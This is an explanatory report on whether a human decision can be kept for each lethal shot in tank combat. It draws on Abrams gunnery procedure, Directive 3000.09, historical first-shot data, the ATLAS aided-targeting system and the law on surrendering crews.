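# Human control of lethal force in tank combat: is there time for a person to decide?

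## How a tank crew decides to fire, and what a human-in-the-loop rule asks

The question of human control of lethal force in tank combat is who, or what, decides to fire a tank's weapons at a particular target. Tank crews often have only seconds between seeing an enemy vehicle and coming under fire from it, so some people conclude that a rule requiring a human decision before each lethal shot cannot last. Others reply that the decision takes little time, or that a person can authorise fire in advance.

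All of these positions depend on assumptions about what the decision to fire is and when in the firing process it occurs. The crew of a modern tank already relies on a good deal of machinery to fire the gun, and the rules cited in this debate require less than most readers would guess.

### One shot from an Abrams

The M1 Abrams, the US Army's main battle tank, has a crew of four. The driver sits in the hull. In the turret, the commander directs the tank, the gunner aims and fires the main gun, and the loader puts each round into the breech by hand. In *M1 Tank Gunnery*, an analysis for the US Army Research Institute, Meade (1989) split the crew's work into three stages: acquiring a target, engaging it, and assessing what the shot did. The basic division of labour is still the same, although the equipment has changed since then.

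Acquisition begins with a search, in which the commander and the gunner scan through their sights throughout the mission. A crew member then detects a shape or a hot spot that could be a vehicle. If the loader sees it first, the loader calls out "tank, left front" to tell the others where to look. Next, the commander and the gunner work out what the object is and whose it is. They aim for positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful target. The commander decides whether to engage only after this identification. Meade treated the decision as the last step in a sequence that starts with the search, so that a crew enters an engagement only after completing every earlier step.

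A tank crew decides whether to fire within limits set by earlier orders. Rules of engagement (a commander's or government's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used) apply before the tank leaves its assembly area. A weapons control status of hold, tight or free sets how sure the crew must be about a target before firing.

Once the commander has decided, the firing drill starts with a fire command, a short standard sequence of words that directs the gunner onto the target and orders the shot. In its long form, the commander alerts the gunner, names the ammunition and describes the target. The gunner swings the turret until the target is in the sight and answers "identified". This means only that the gunner has found what the commander described; it doesn't confirm whose vehicle it is. The gunner then measures the range with a laser, and a ballistic computer corrects the aim.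 Meanwhile the loader puts a round in the breech and calls "up" when the gun is ready. The commander says "fire", and the gunner squeezes the trigger.

Crews can now complete a fire command with fewer words. *Training Circular 3-20.31-120 Gunnery* (2025), an article by the U.S. Army's gunnery branch introducing the new Abrams manual, explains that a gunner can report a target together with its range, as in "tank, one-four-hundred" for a tank at 1,400 metres. This report replaces the alert, the description and the call of "identified". The commander waits for the loader's "up", assesses the report and the target, and then gives the one-word command to fire.

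The word "fire" is the human authorisation. The Army calls it the command of execution, the last element of the fire command, and it releases the shot. A machine could carry out every earlier physical step, from searching to aiming, without firing at anyone.

In Meade's model, though, the commander decides to engage before the firing drill and authorises the shot at the end of it, with the command of execution, "fire". In between, while the gunner lays the gun and finds the range and the loader loads, the commander can keep watching the target and withhold fire by staying silent. So "fire" often confirms a decision made a little earlier. Gunnery times are needed to tell how much time, if any, this confirmation adds.

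The Army trains the spoken drill mainly for speed, so the drill should not be treated as a legal safeguard in itself. Under the current scoring, a crew must kill every target to pass an engagement. If it does so fast enough but says things out of sequence, it takes a five-point penalty and still passes. The Army does ask crews to check the target. Soldier Systems' *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain*, a notice about the companion manual on the whole engagement process, describes the aim as rapid fire on "a confirmed threat" while reducing or eliminating both fratricide (the killing of friendly troops by their own side) and collateral damage. A human-in-the-loop rule is meant to protect this confirmation, but a commander can say "fire" after checking the target thoroughly or barely at all.

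Sometimes the same person both authorises the shot and fires it. The commander has a separate control handle and trigger, and the new manual includes practice engagements that the commander fires.

Real engagements are also messier than the sequence above. Meade counted 4,618 possible patterns of crew behaviour in an engagement. The gunner fires in 4,068 of them, and all but 66 of those include a response to an equipment failure. Much of the variation is in which sight the crew uses, how it gets the range, and whether the gunner fires with the electrical trigger or a manual device. A rule about human control has to fit all of these patterns, including those where the laser is broken and someone has to estimate the range.

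### The same shot with a person in, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for human control describes a loop of decisions and a person's place in it.

*Human in the loop* means that the weapon cannot fire at a target until a person approves that target. Today's Abrams meets this definition without any special rule, because the gun does nothing until someone in the turret fires it. Now suppose the tank also has aided target recognition, software that finds and labels likely targets in sensor images but leaves the decision to fire to a person. A computer then turns the turret toward the vehicle it ranks as most dangerous, measures the range, and draws a box around the vehicle on the commander's screen. The searching, detecting, aiming and ranging are now automated, along with a first guess at the identification, but a person is still in the loop as long as the gun cannot fire until the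 commander approves the vehicle in the box.

*Human on the loop* means that the weapon selects a target and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In this case, the software finds the same vehicle, classifies it as an enemy tank, aims and fires. The commander watches on the screen with a thumb over a stop button.

With a *human out of the loop*, the weapon selects a target and fires, and nobody can stop it. For instance, the tank might have no crew and have lost its radio link to the person supervising it.

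The quickest way to tell these apart is by what happens if the commander says nothing. With a person in the loop, the gun does not fire. With a person on or out of the loop, it fires, but only a commander on the loop could have stopped it.

Whether a commander is "on" the loop or "out of" it can depend on how much time the commander has. Christian Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, argued that, as far as time is concerned, human control is meaningful only if a person has a real opportunity to override the machine and prevent a mistake. A stop button gives no such opportunity if the gun fires before the commander has taken in what the software has chosen. With the same turret and button, a commander could therefore be on the loop against a slow, distant target but effectively out of it against a sudden,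 close one.

Enemark also worried about designs that let a person transfer a critical function to the machine by flicking a switch, since control is worth less when someone can give it up so easily. A tank with "manual" and "automatic" settings would be one such design.

Under the definition, approval applies to the target, so firing again at a vehicle after a miss doesn't require new approval, but firing at a second vehicle does.

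### What the rules require

The rule that comes up most in these arguments is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The text doesn't require a person to approve each target, though it is easy to read it that way.

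The directive requires weapons to be designed to *allow* human judgement, but it doesn't specify when that judgement happens or what exactly it is about. It doesn't define "appropriate" either. Its glossary has entries for "operator" and "target selection", but none for appropriate levels of judgement.

The directive also sets out a demanding procedure for approving weapons that pick their own targets, which implies that it does not forbid them. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before it enters formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before the military fields it. Any of these officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews for urgent military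 need. When the 2023 text came out, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The exemption that matters most for tanks covers weapons that, under an operator's supervision, defend a crewed vehicle by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target materiel. An active protection system, which detects an incoming rocket or missile and automatically destroys or diverts it, fits this description well. The word "intercepting" suggests that the exemption covers firing at the incoming round but not at an enemy tank that is about to shoot, even if the tank counts as materiel.

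Even the directive's most restrictive category does not require a person to decide on each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "human in the loop" roughly to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, and "human on the loop" most closely to operator-supervised autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only what an operator has selected, but that can be a "specific target group" as well as a single target, and the department's examples of such a group include "a particular formation of enemy tanks". An operator could therefore select a column of ten tanks once and leave the weapon to attack them one after another. The definition expressly excludes general classes and types of target, so selecting a model of tank wherever it appears would not qualify. A weapon that fires at anything matching a type counts as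 autonomous and has to go through the senior review.

The directive also addresses the switch that bothered Enemark. It classifies a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous for review purposes, even if its users promise to leave it in semi-autonomous mode.

The directive hardly applies to an ordinary Abrams firing an unguided round. It excludes unguided munitions, although it does cover autonomous functions in the vehicle that fires them. In today's tank, the trigger, the crew drill and the rules of engagement keep a person in the loop.

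The 2023 text may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's current title) 90 days to issue an update, followed by yearly reviews. The memorandum does not repeat the phrase about human judgement. It calls for AI that is "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop would satisfy that definition. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that a hasty revision risked friendly-fire incidents, and asked how the new version would prevent them.

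The 90 days ran out in early September. The revised directive had not appeared by 27 September, according to an IANS news report of that date, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The Pentagon does not seem to have released it by early December either, though it could have finished a version without publishing it. For now, the 2023 wording is the latest available to the public.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and an expected shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which fairly describes a person on the loop. This passage is from a chapter about the future in a joint targeting manual, so it changes nothing for tank crews today. A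 Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The second claim is much firmer than the first, because "critical operational decisions" could mean decisions about each target or the order to begin an attack.

Congress may put the directive's phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is slightly stronger than the directive, which requires only that weapons allow people to exercise that judgement, but it leaves "appropriate" as open as before.

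American allies word their policies differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, counts three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. Enemark quotes the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, which says human control "will vary according to the context" of each system but "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes is essential". Judgement over outcomes is, again, different from approval of each target. The ministry had also given an assurance that it did not operate or plan to develop lethal autonomous weapons, but Enemark points out that Britain defined "autonomous" very narrowly, requiring a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". A gun that recognises tanks and shoots at them does not meet that definition, so the assurance may never have covered it. No treaty sets a tighter rule. *We Like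 War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that the November talks in Geneva ended in two more years of work and no binding rules.

The requirement for a human decision comes in two versions, and people on both sides of the argument switch between them. The strict version, human in the loop as defined above, requires a person to approve each target before the weapon can fire at it. Enemark calls this a "green-light" arrangement, with a presumption against firing at anything the software has picked. The loose version requires human judgement somewhere, which could be in the design of the weapon, in the choice of when and where to switch it on, or in someone's ability to stop it. Advance authorisation, in which a person permits the weapon to fire at whatever meets stated conditions of type, place and time, can satisfy only the loose version. The published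 American and British policies both set the loose version.

Engagement 65, an exercise in the new Abrams manual, shows how much the two versions differ. A tank in a defensive position faces troops at 400 metres, a stationary personnel carrier at 1,600, a stationary tank at 2,000 and a moving tank at 2,200, and the crew has a little under a minute to engage all four. Under the strict version, somebody has to make four decisions in that time. Under Directive 3000.09, an operator of a semi-autonomous turret could make just one if the four targets belonged to a single formation. If the senior officials had approved a fully autonomous turret, the last human decision could be to switch it on, before any of the targets came into view.

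## The case that tank combat is too fast for a human decision on each target

Engagement 65 gives a crew nearly a minute for four targets, and targets on a gunnery range don't shoot back. People who doubt that the strict rule can survive a war have a shorter and more dangerous moment in mind, when two tanks find each other and the slower crew dies. Their argument runs like this:

1. In a fight between tanks, the side that fires first usually wins.
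2. Waiting for a person to approve each target delays the first shot.
3. An enemy may field tanks that don't wait.
4. Between otherwise equal forces, then, the one that waits will lose more tanks and more battles.
5. An army that is losing for this reason will drop the rule, whatever it promised in peacetime.

The argument does not depend on people being especially slow. If two equal crews see each other at the same moment, and each can hit with its first round, half a second may decide which survives. The conclusion is also only a forecast, so someone who thought that tanks firing on their own would be a catastrophe could still accept every step.

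### Who fired first in 1944 and 1945

The main evidence that firing first wins dates from the Second World War. Hardison (1954) used after-action reports, combat interviews, journals and unit histories from the American 3rd and 4th Armoured Divisions to reconstruct 129 actions in north-west Europe between August 1944 and March 1945. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories published the study as Memorandum Report 798.

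Hardison counted an engagement as starting when one side opened aimed, direct fire on the other. In 68 engagements he could establish which side fired first and how many weapons were used and lost. He counted weapons rather than tanks because many were anti-tank guns and self-propelled guns.

| Who fired first | Engagements | Losses of the side firing first | Losses of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
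| Attacker | 11 | 12 of 88 (14%) | 30 of 64 (47%) |
| Defender | 57 | 22 of 238 (9%) | 154 of 397 (39%) |
| Total | 68 | 34 of 326 (10%) | 184 of 461 (40%) |

The side that fired first lost a tenth of its weapons, while the other side lost two-fifths. Hardison called this a great advantage. In 100 of the 129 actions, one side lost nothing.

H. K. Weiss, in another paper from the same laboratories, fitted a formula to these engagements. If *m* tanks fire first at *n* opponents, the share of the opponents lost is

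$$\frac{n_c}{n} = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{L\,(m/n)}{1 + a\,(m/n)}\right)$$

Here *L* is the average number of rounds that each tank on the first side fires, multiplied by the chance that a round kills. The constant *a* limits how many tanks can usefully fire at one target. Weiss put *L* at 2 and *a* at 0.8. With these values and equal numbers, the side firing second loses about two-thirds of its tanks. Even a side outnumbered two to one destroys about half of its opponents if it fires first. Hardison thought the curve matched the averages closely, though individual fights varied widely around it.

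However, the formula doesn't include time. It gives the same losses whether a side fired first by half a second or by five minutes, so it can't show how a short delay affects losses.

The US Army's 1977 tank gunnery manual made the simpler claim that whoever fires first wins four times in five. That figure was bound to be popular in an army whose general operations manual, *FM 100-5*, had told it a year earlier to prepare above all "to win the first battle of the next war".

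The source of the number is less clear. It may be Report 798, since 184 of the 218 weapons lost in those 68 engagements, or 84%, belonged to the side that fired second. If so, the manual presented a share of losses as a share of wins. The two differ because in roughly half of Hardison's engagements, both sides broke off while they still had weapons left.

### The opening seconds of 73 Easting

The Battle of 73 Easting, named after a map grid line, took place in the Iraqi desert on 26 February 1991. McMaster's *Battle of 73 Easting* describes the battle from the leading tank. He was the captain of Eagle Troop, which had about 140 soldiers, nine Abrams tanks and twelve Bradley fighting vehicles. He drafted his account just after the ceasefire and corrected it using the troop's log and a return visit to the site.

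At 4:18 p.m., in a sandstorm, McMaster's tank came over a slight rise and his gunner, Staff Sergeant Craig Koch, yelled that there were tanks in front. McMaster counted eight, dug in behind mounds of earth. The laser gave a range of 1,420 metres. McMaster yelled "fire", Koch fired the round already in the gun, and the first Iraqi tank exploded.

Koch swung onto a second, much closer tank that was turning its turret towards them. The loader loaded another round and screamed "up" three seconds after the first kill. McMaster was talking on the radio when Koch fired.

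McMaster mentions no second command to fire. A person still chose that target, but it was the gunner, who had found it and swung the gun onto it by the time the loader finished. Two Iraqi T-72s then fired at McMaster's tank, and their rounds fell short. Koch destroyed another T-72. The troop's other eight Abrams came over the rise, and eight more T-72s burst into flames as the Abrams fired their first rounds. The troop fought through the whole position in 23 minutes without a casualty.

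Another member of the troop describes an even faster engagement in The National Interest's *How the Battle of 73 Easting Was Won*. In his version, the gunner pulled the trigger before the commander had finished speaking, and eight Iraqi tanks were burning within eight seconds. He also says that the nearest Iraqi tanks were only a couple of hundred yards away and that none of the eight fired a shot.

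McMaster is the better witness on both points. He was in the tank, read the range off the laser, and had no obvious reason to invent Iraqi rounds landing on either side of him. A team from the Army's history office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, surveyed the site that spring and reconstructed the battle from logs and interviews. They estimated visibility at 200 to 1,400 metres, which just about allows for McMaster's range.

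The second tank is the one that supports the argument, because its crew was bringing the gun round and could have fired if McMaster's crew had hesitated for a few seconds. Not every engagement that day was so rushed. That morning McMaster had gone after an Iraqi scout vehicle more than two kilometres away, and he had time to joke with a sergeant over the radio about whether it had his name on it before ordering the shot.

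### Firing first is not the same as being fast

The main objection is that all of this evidence concerns firing first, and a crew can fire first without being quick. The defenders fired first in 57 of Hardison's 68 engagements. They had usually picked their ground, and they sat behind cover while the attackers drove into view. A crew in that position will do well however it makes its decisions, so some of the gap between 10% and 40% is due to cover and surprise.

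In the eleven engagements in which the attacker fired first, attackers lost 14% of their weapons and destroyed 47% of the defenders'. Attackers can't sit and wait as defenders can, so these results suggest that the first shot is an advantage in itself, which supports the case for speed. But eleven engagements is a small sample, and some of these attackers also had cover. In one case, seventeen Shermans used the houses of a village for protection while they fired at three Panthers that mud had confined to the roads.

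Hardison's appendix, which briefly describes many of the actions, is more useful here than the totals. In one action, fifteen Shermans drove 1,500 yards in view of at least one German anti-tank gun before the guns opened fire and destroyed four of them. Driving that far takes two and a half minutes even at 20 miles an hour. In another, on a very dark night, American crews held their fire against attacking Panthers until they were sure of a hit, at about 50 yards. These gunners fired first because they had waited, so a rule requiring someone to approve the target would not have put them at a disadvantage.

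The appendix also describes the kind of fight the argument is about. Five Shermans and three Panthers blundered into each other at 700 yards, with both sides moving and neither in cover. The Shermans fired first, destroyed all three Panthers and lost one tank. Hardison thought that how quickly a crew fired the killing shot could become decisive in meetings like this, where both sides notice each other at once, but he didn't say how often they happened.

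At 73 Easting, the Iraqis had a sound plan in theory: they had dug in behind the rise to surprise anyone who came over it. The Americans still fired first, because they had destroyed the Iraqi scouts earlier in the day and the sandstorm hid their approaching tanks. Firing faster would have done little to help crews who didn't know that anyone was coming. The Americans also had better equipment, with a stabilised gun that stayed on target while the tank moved and thermal sights that had picked out hot spots through the sand before the attack.

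Hardison concluded that the critical weakness of tanks on both sides was that their crews couldn't find out exactly where the enemy was. He recommended giving crews better means of detection and shortening the time between identifying a target and scoring a killing hit. The historical record therefore supports the claim that firing first wins engagements. It gives much less support to the claim that a person who takes a second or two to decide loses the first shot, except when opposing crews spot each other at the same time. The effect of a delay in that case has to be calculated, because nobody timed it in 1944.

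### Three targets in the time of one

Software changes the argument because it can take over the searching, which Hardison's crews did badly. The US Army's main attempt to put such software in a tank is ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System. The word "Aided" was originally "Automated". Defense Daily's *Army Holding Industry Day In March For New Autonomous Weapon Targeting Program* uses the earlier name and reports that the Army was looking for "autonomous target acquisition technology".

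The Army showed a prototype to reporters at Aberdeen Proving Ground in October 2020. As C4ISRNET described it, an infrared sensor on the turret constantly scans the surroundings, and an algorithm picks out likely threats from the images. Close-ups of these threats appear on the left of a touchscreen. When the operator taps one, the turret turns to aim the gun at the center of the threat, and the system recommends ammunition and a type of fire. The system keeps a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the operator can accept the recommendation and pull the trigger, change the settings, or break off.

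The Army wanted crews to engage targets faster. *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, an Army video (Thompson, 2020), presents the system as letting crews engage three targets in the time normally needed for one. According to Breaking Defense, the project's slogan was "time is a weapon".

The three-for-one rate was still a goal. Officials at Aberdeen declined to tell C4ISRNET how much faster ATLAS was than an ordinary crew. The 40-odd soldiers who had tried it were there to give feedback on the interface, and none had fired a live round with it.

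Breaking Defense's reporter added that ATLAS "could be faster still" if the Army took the human gunner out of the loop and let the AI fire. This was his own untested observation, but it sums up the technological version of the argument. As the rest of an engagement gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the time and looks more like the bottleneck. In an invented example, an engagement takes twelve seconds, two of which a person spends approving the target. If machinery cuts the other ten seconds to two, the engagement takes four seconds, the threefold speedup that ATLAS aimed for, and approval rises from a sixth of the total to half.

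The same numbers are also a reason to keep the person. Automating the manual steps saves eight seconds, and removing the person saves only two more. An army that adopts something like ATLAS gets most of the gain while keeping its rule on human control, and it may also see the enemy sooner. The gain in practice depends on how carefully the operator checks what the software has picked, which C4ISRNET says crews would still have to be trained to do.

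Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve a weapon that picks its own targets, so the Army could remove the gunner without a change in American policy, though the reporter thought otherwise. He also wrote that the Army hoped AI would let one person do the jobs of both commander and gunner, and eventually run several robotic vehicles from a distance. He doubted that this was wise. A person would still decide on each shot, but would have more to watch and no crewmate to question the decision.

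*M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* (The War Zone, 2023) reported on photographs of an Abrams taken in November 2022 at Project Convergence, an Army experiment in California. The tank carried the ATLAS sensor behind its gun, along with the laser gear that armies use to score mock battles. Commanders still chose the targets. The article suggested that the technology could be a step toward larger uncrewed vehicles, a speculative but not unreasonable idea.

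Since then, aided target recognition has spread more visibly than ATLAS itself. The Army research centre that co-developed ATLAS is working on target recognition for small drones, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025). Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) reported that a similar tool from BAE Systems would go on Bradleys and armoured personnel carriers in two Army exercises.

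The next Abrams, the M1E3, could be where this leads. The Army unveiled it in January (Sampson, 2026, *Army unveils a sneak peek of the Abrams tank prototype, M1E3*). It plans to include an automatic loader, which could cut the crew from four to three (Zimo, 2026, *Američka vojska službeno objavila prve fotografije najnovije verzije tenka Abrams*). Anduril and Applied Intuition are developing the tank's "autonomy capability", according to Defense Daily's *Army To Begin Testing M1E3 Abrams This Summer* (2026), which also reports plans for trials with units from the summer into early autumn and production about a year after they finish. By 7 October, the chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff had tried an early version, according to Lrytas' *Jų kraujas, mūsų plienas* (2026).

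"Autonomy" could mean driving, targeting or both, and the Army doesn't seem to have said whether the tank carries anything descended from ATLAS. OKDIARIO's *Ucrania cambia los planes del tanque más importante de Estados Unidos* (2026) warns that using AI tools to design the tank doesn't confirm that it will fight autonomously. As far as anyone outside the programme can tell, the Army has not removed the gunner from the decision to fire in any tank six years after the reporter's remark.

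### General Murray's hundred decisions

General Mike Murray, then the head of Army Futures Command, which is in charge of modernising the Army, was probably the most senior person to raise the problem of speed in public. Breaking Defense reported his speech to a conference on the law of future war, in which he asked whether a human could work out which targets to engage first "and then make 100 individual engagement decisions".

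He was talking about a swarm of a hundred or more drones, flying low and jamming American sensors to escape detection until the last moment. He asked whether a human in the loop was necessary against an unmanned target, but said a human must be involved in any decision to use lethal force against a person. That requirement would apply to firing on an enemy tank with a crew in it.

Hardison's tank fights also involved far fewer targets than a swarm. The average engagement had about thirteen weapons, counting both sides, and in half of the engagements the Germans had three or fewer. With three targets split among an American platoon's four or five tanks, each commander had about one decision to make. McMaster faced eight tanks by himself, but only for a few seconds.

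Murray's distinction will be harder to apply if armies field uncrewed tanks, because a commander looking at a hot shape through a thermal sight can't tell whether anyone is inside. Murray's distinction would let a machine fire at an empty vehicle by itself but require a person's approval to fire at a crewed one, so a person or a machine would first have to tell them apart.

People also quote Murray's warning that commanders won't have "30 seconds to stand around a mapboard", but he was talking about senior officers consulting a military lawyer before they order an attack. Tank crews have never had that much time. In the same speech, he described an experiment in which software cut the time to get satellite targeting data to the artillery from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. A person approved each order before it went to the guns, and that approval was evidently quick enough.

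### An enemy that does not wait

The argument from competition needs only the possibility that an enemy's tanks will fire without a human decision. Breaking Defense's article on ATLAS contrasts an American military wary of unsupervised weapons with Russia and China, though it gives no example of a Russian or Chinese tank that fires by itself. An army that stops requiring a human decision gains some first shots if its enemy still requires one, and avoids losing some if its enemy doesn't. Dropping the requirement looks better either way, so two armies that would both prefer to keep it could both end up without it.

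An agreement to require human approval would be hard to police, because a turret that waits for approval can look identical from outside to one that doesn't, and the difference may be one software setting. A country could comply until the first week of a war and then change the setting overnight. The United States already has a legal route for this in Directive 3000.09's waiver for urgent military need.

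This reasoning assumes that a machine firing by itself is a net gain for the side that uses it. If the software sometimes mistakes a friendly tank for an enemy one, that side has to weigh the time saved against its own tanks that the software destroys.

The forecast that a losing army will drop the rule also doesn't account for how much disadvantage armies already accept. In the 26 engagements in Hardison's table in which the Allies attacked and the Germans fired first, the Allies lost 76 of their 283 weapons and destroyed only 14 of the Germans' 70. They kept attacking because they couldn't take ground any other way and had the tanks to replace the ones they lost. The Allies won the war despite the heavy losses from firing second, but a smaller army, or one fighting an equal, might not have been able to sustain them.

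## The case for a human decision on each target

People who want a person to approve each target can accept that firing first wins tank fights. They doubt that approval causes a crew to fire second, and they think it worth keeping even where it has drawbacks. They offer three independent arguments: a practical one about speed, a legal one about judgement at the moment of attack, and a moral one about responsibility and dignity.

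### Automate the work and keep the decision

Most of a crew's work between seeing a vehicle and shooting at it does not involve deciding whether to destroy it. Machines already measure the range and adjust the aim, and in many tanks, including the Soviet-designed T-72, a mechanical loader replaces the fourth crew member. Supporters of a human decision would let machines do all of this, along with much of the searching, as long as a person still releases the shot.

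The US Army defended its ATLAS targeting system after critics took it for a killer robot. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, quotes Army engineer Don Reago, who compared the system to "an extra soldier in the tank". The software suggests targets but doesn't determine whether they are hostile.

The commander can also keep checking the target during aiming and loading, but faster machinery shortens this time, and a turret that aims and loads in a second allows very little of it.

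Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, doubts that the work and the decision separate so neatly. She thinks targeting software shapes a person's judgement, while the practical argument treats it as a tool that serves that judgement without changing it. The operator sees what the software has picked out, as its interface presents it, and chooses among the few actions on offer. In her view, this limits human control by restricting what people can take in, what they can know about how the machine reached its suggestion, and how long they have.

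The most obvious obstacle to human control in a tank is the shortage of time. Schwarz lists the usual conditions for "meaningful human control", which include enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to make an informed decision, and a chance to act in time. A commander who has half a second to accept or reject a target marked on a screen meets hardly any of these conditions, and so has only nominal control of the gun.

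Enemark made a similar point about stop buttons. But when the gun has to wait for approval, a commander who runs out of time loses the shot, and soon learns to approve shots before checking the target.

One response is to give the person some of the time that automation saves. In the invented engagement that automation cut from twelve seconds to four, the commander had two seconds to approve the target. Giving the commander four seconds would lengthen the engagement to six, still half the original time. Schwarz would probably not be satisfied, since she doubts that people can be in adequate moral control of such systems at all. An army worried about a faster enemy might not want to add the two seconds either.

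### The law, and a crew climbing out of a tank

The legal argument gives a reason to want a human decision, while the practical argument shows at most that one is workable. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarises the rules that international humanitarian law sets for how parties to a conflict may fight: they must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them.

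Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, states these rules more fully than any other treaty. The United States and Turkey are not parties to it, though the United States accepts much of it as customary law.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

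*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the civilian harm would be excessive.

All of this depends on circumstances, which can change between an order and a shot. According to A News, a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. It is hard to weigh the harm to people near a target without knowing where the target will be.

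Suppose an Abrams hits an enemy tank at 800 metres. The enemy tank stops and begins to smoke, and its crew of three start to climb out. The Abrams has another round loaded. May it fire again?

The vehicle remains a military objective if its turret is still turning towards the Abrams. If it has only lost a track, the enemy could repair it overnight, so destroying it still offers an advantage. But if it is burning from end to end with its ammunition exploding, another round may achieve nothing, and the wreck may no longer meet the second test for a military objective.

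Tank crew members are protected from attack when they are hors de combat (out of the fight). This applies if they are in the enemy's power, clearly show that they intend to surrender, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose that protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Leaving the tank doesn't by itself protect them. Additional Protocol I protects people parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but it has no equivalent rule for people bailing out of a tank.

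The Abrams may lawfully shoot at the three if they jump down with rifles and run for a ditch, but not if they stand by the hull with their hands up. If one lies unconscious across the hatch while the other two run, the law protects only the unconscious one.

The decision is harder when a lawful target and a protected person are close together. Suppose a man with his hands up is standing next to a disabled tank that could be repaired. The tank is still a lawful target, but the man isn't. Proportionality covers civilians, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers enemy soldiers who are hors de combat. If nobody is shooting at the Abrams, its commander can avoid the question by waiting until the man has walked clear.

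Software that recognises vehicles could report the same tank model in every one of these cases. The decision to fire depends on whether someone has raised their hands, which way they are running, or whether they are moving at all. Engineers might train a machine to notice these things, but they would have to do so deliberately and test it on people who surrender in different ways, in smoke and at night. A person already knows what surrender is, though a frightened gunner might not see it at 800 metres.

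The example also shows a gap in the strict rule, which requires approval of each target but not of each round. An automatic turret with permission to destroy the tank could keep shooting while the crew climbed out without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the approval would have to lapse when the target's condition changed, and the people leaving the tank would have to count as new targets. Today's Abrams avoids the problem because someone has to squeeze the trigger for every round.

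The treaty also does not clearly require a decision for each target. It places its main duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and an attack can include many shots at many vehicles. An officer who has good reason to think that a valley contains only enemy armour could make the necessary judgements once and order a platoon to attack all the armour there. The duty to suspend the attack still applies, so there has to be some way of noticing when civilians enter the valley or a crew surrenders.

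### Why tanks are the hardest case

Tanks rarely raise the problem behind many objections to autonomous weapons, which is that a machine might make mistakes about civilians. It might confuse a farmer carrying a tool with a fighter carrying a rifle, or attack a pickup truck that no longer carries a machine gun. A tank is a military objective by its nature, meaning its military character doesn't depend on who uses it or why. It is also large and looks very little like any civilian vehicle.

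That removes much, but not all, of the usual reason for a human check. Somebody still has to establish whose tank it is. The rule of distinction has little to do with this, since it protects civilians and an army's own tanks are not civilian objects, but the army has every reason to avoid hitting them. There may also be civilians in the house behind the tank. Other armoured vehicles are harder to classify than tanks. Armies have built ambulances on the hull of the M113 troop carrier, and the law protects an ambulance even when its outline matches that of a lawful target.

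The legal argument is therefore weakest in open desert with no civilians for miles, and much stronger in a town. Even in the desert, it applies when a crew tries to surrender.

In a working paper for the UN talks in August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes international humanitarian law, recommended banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

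A tank falls on the permitted side of this line, though the permission would come with conditions. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations included limits on how long and over what area an autonomous weapon operates, limits on its use where civilians are present, and a requirement that a person supervise it and be able to intervene in time, which this report calls a person on the loop. The ICRC wants a binding treaty, but it does not ask for a human decision on each enemy tank.

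Destroying a tank often kills some of its crew, so the ICRC's proposal depends on the word "directly". A weapon that detects the shape of a tank is targeting an object, even if people die inside it. If it fired at the crew after they climbed out, it would be targeting humans directly. Under this rule, a turret could destroy the tank by itself but would need a person's decision before firing at the survivors.

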